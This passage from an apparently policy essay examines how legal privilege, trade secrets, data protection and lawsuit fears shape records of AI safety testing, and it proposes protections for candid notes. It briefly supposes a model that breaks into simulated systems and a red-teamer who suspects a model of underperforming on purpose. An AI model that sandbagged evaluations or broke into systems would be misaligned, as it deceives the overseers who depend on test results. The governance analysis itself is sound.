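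A company may try to protect its documents by involving lawyers. In the US, attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold from a court its confidential requests for legal advice and the lawyer's replies. A related rule protects material prepared because litigation is expected. Neither protects the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If the model broke into the simulated bank five times, the company can't make that fact privileged by emailing it to a lawyer.

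The bank Capital One discovered another limit after a data breach in 2019. Its lawyers had commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. The fictional company would probably have to hand over the two-page report for its release committee for the same reason. It could probably withhold a memo from its lawyers on whether a release would break the law.

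A company that relies on a privileged report to prove that it tested carefully will usually have to let the other side see the report.

### Secrets, personal data and staff time

Trade secrets and hazardous material can both justify leaving details out of a public report. Secrecy is a poor reason not to record an elicitation method at all, because the company's own staff will need it for the next model. A correct protocol for making a pathogen, however, is dangerous in any file that could be stolen, so a developer may reasonably store fewer copies or give the only copy to a government institute.

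The EU's data protection rules forbid companies to keep information about identifiable people for longer than necessary, which conflicts with Measure 10.1's requirement to keep documentation for ten years. A developer can usually satisfy both by replacing testers' names with codes in the main record and deleting the list that links codes to names before the ten years end. The developer could then no longer ask those testers what they had seen.

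Staff time is a more ordinary reason to write less. Writing a note takes a minute, but if somebody sues, lawyers may have to review thousands of notes before handing any over. The Safety and Security Chapter allows for limited resources by making the level of detail proportionate to the risk and permitting simpler compliance for smaller companies.

### Candour

Suppose a red-teamer has read three odd transcripts and suspects, without proof, that a model is performing badly on purpose. If she writes it down, colleagues can investigate. But if the model later harms someone in an unrelated way, a lawyer may read her note to a jury as evidence that the company knew its model was dangerous. Hindsight bias may make it hard for jurors to see how uncertain she was.

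Even if her employer doesn't forbid such notes, staff may raise their doubts by phone and put only the scores in the file after one training session on "careful writing". A rule requiring the company to disclose more could then leave readers with less information and no way to see what was missing. It would also put honest companies at a disadvantage, since a company that never looked for deliberate underperformance would have no awkward notes to hand over.

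The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For years its staff taped the meetings and kept transcripts, but most members believed nobody kept a verbatim record. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the transcripts existed and agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read their words.

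*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement about interest rates. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to analyse the topics and language of the same meetings. It compared new members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with experienced ones. The new members conformed more after the change, but also seemed better prepared. On the paper's measure of influence over the discussion, the benefit from preparation was larger than the loss from conformity.

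These studies support the worry about candour, but they don't show that secrecy produces better decisions. The effect on testers may be smaller, because the committee's members knew that their names and words would become public, whereas most notes on safety tests will never leave the company. But it could also be larger, because a tester can easily leave a form blank, while the central bankers couldn't avoid speaking at their meetings.

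Fear of lawsuits has changed what people write in cybersecurity, a field closely related to AI safety testing. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches, including lawyers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or not to write a report at all, because what they wrote could be used in court. As a result, companies lost useful advice. Interviews can't establish how common this is.

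### Ways to protect honest notes

One response is to protect people who report problems. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and others to report safety problems. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded. The system supplements flight recorders.

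US law on patient safety makes a similar distinction. Under a 2005 act, hospitals can send analyses of their errors to special organisations, and these analyses are privileged, but the patient's original medical record is not. A similar rule for AI would protect the red-teamer's speculation about the three transcripts but not the transcripts themselves. This compromise is attractive, although a company might label too much of its material as analysis. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat the release committee's reasons, which are partly opinion but essential for judging the decision.

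California already protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on any investigation. These rules help somebody who has decided to raise an alarm more than they help a tester with a vague doubt, who may not think of herself as a whistleblower.

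Tiered access is another response. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. These rules stop journalists and competitors from getting the documents from the government, but they don't by themselves stop a plaintiff from demanding the originals from the company. Tiered access therefore deals better with trade secrets and hazardous content than with the fear of lawsuits.

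Deleting old notes looks less suspicious if a company set a fixed retention period in advance and applies it to everything. In the US, a company must suspend deletion once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the fictional company shortened its retention period a week after the break-in at the hospital, a judge would probably ask it to explain the change.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, if a federal judge finds that a company deliberately deprived its opponent of electronic evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. Because these penalties don't punish a failure to create records, they may by themselves encourage people to write less down.

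A duty to record specific facts removes much of the advantage of writing less. If the law required testers to record a reason for every repeated run, leaving it out would be a violation, and a tester who included it would only be following the rules. The duty could cover only facts that software can save and a few short explanations, so staff wouldn't have to write down every passing worry.

Good notes can also protect a company accused of lying. The three state laws excuse a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, so the company will want to prove that it believed what it published. Suppose the 40% in the system card turns out to be wrong because of a fault in the harness. A note from 4 February showing that staff had checked the harness and found no problems would be far more persuasive than a manager's assurance two years later.
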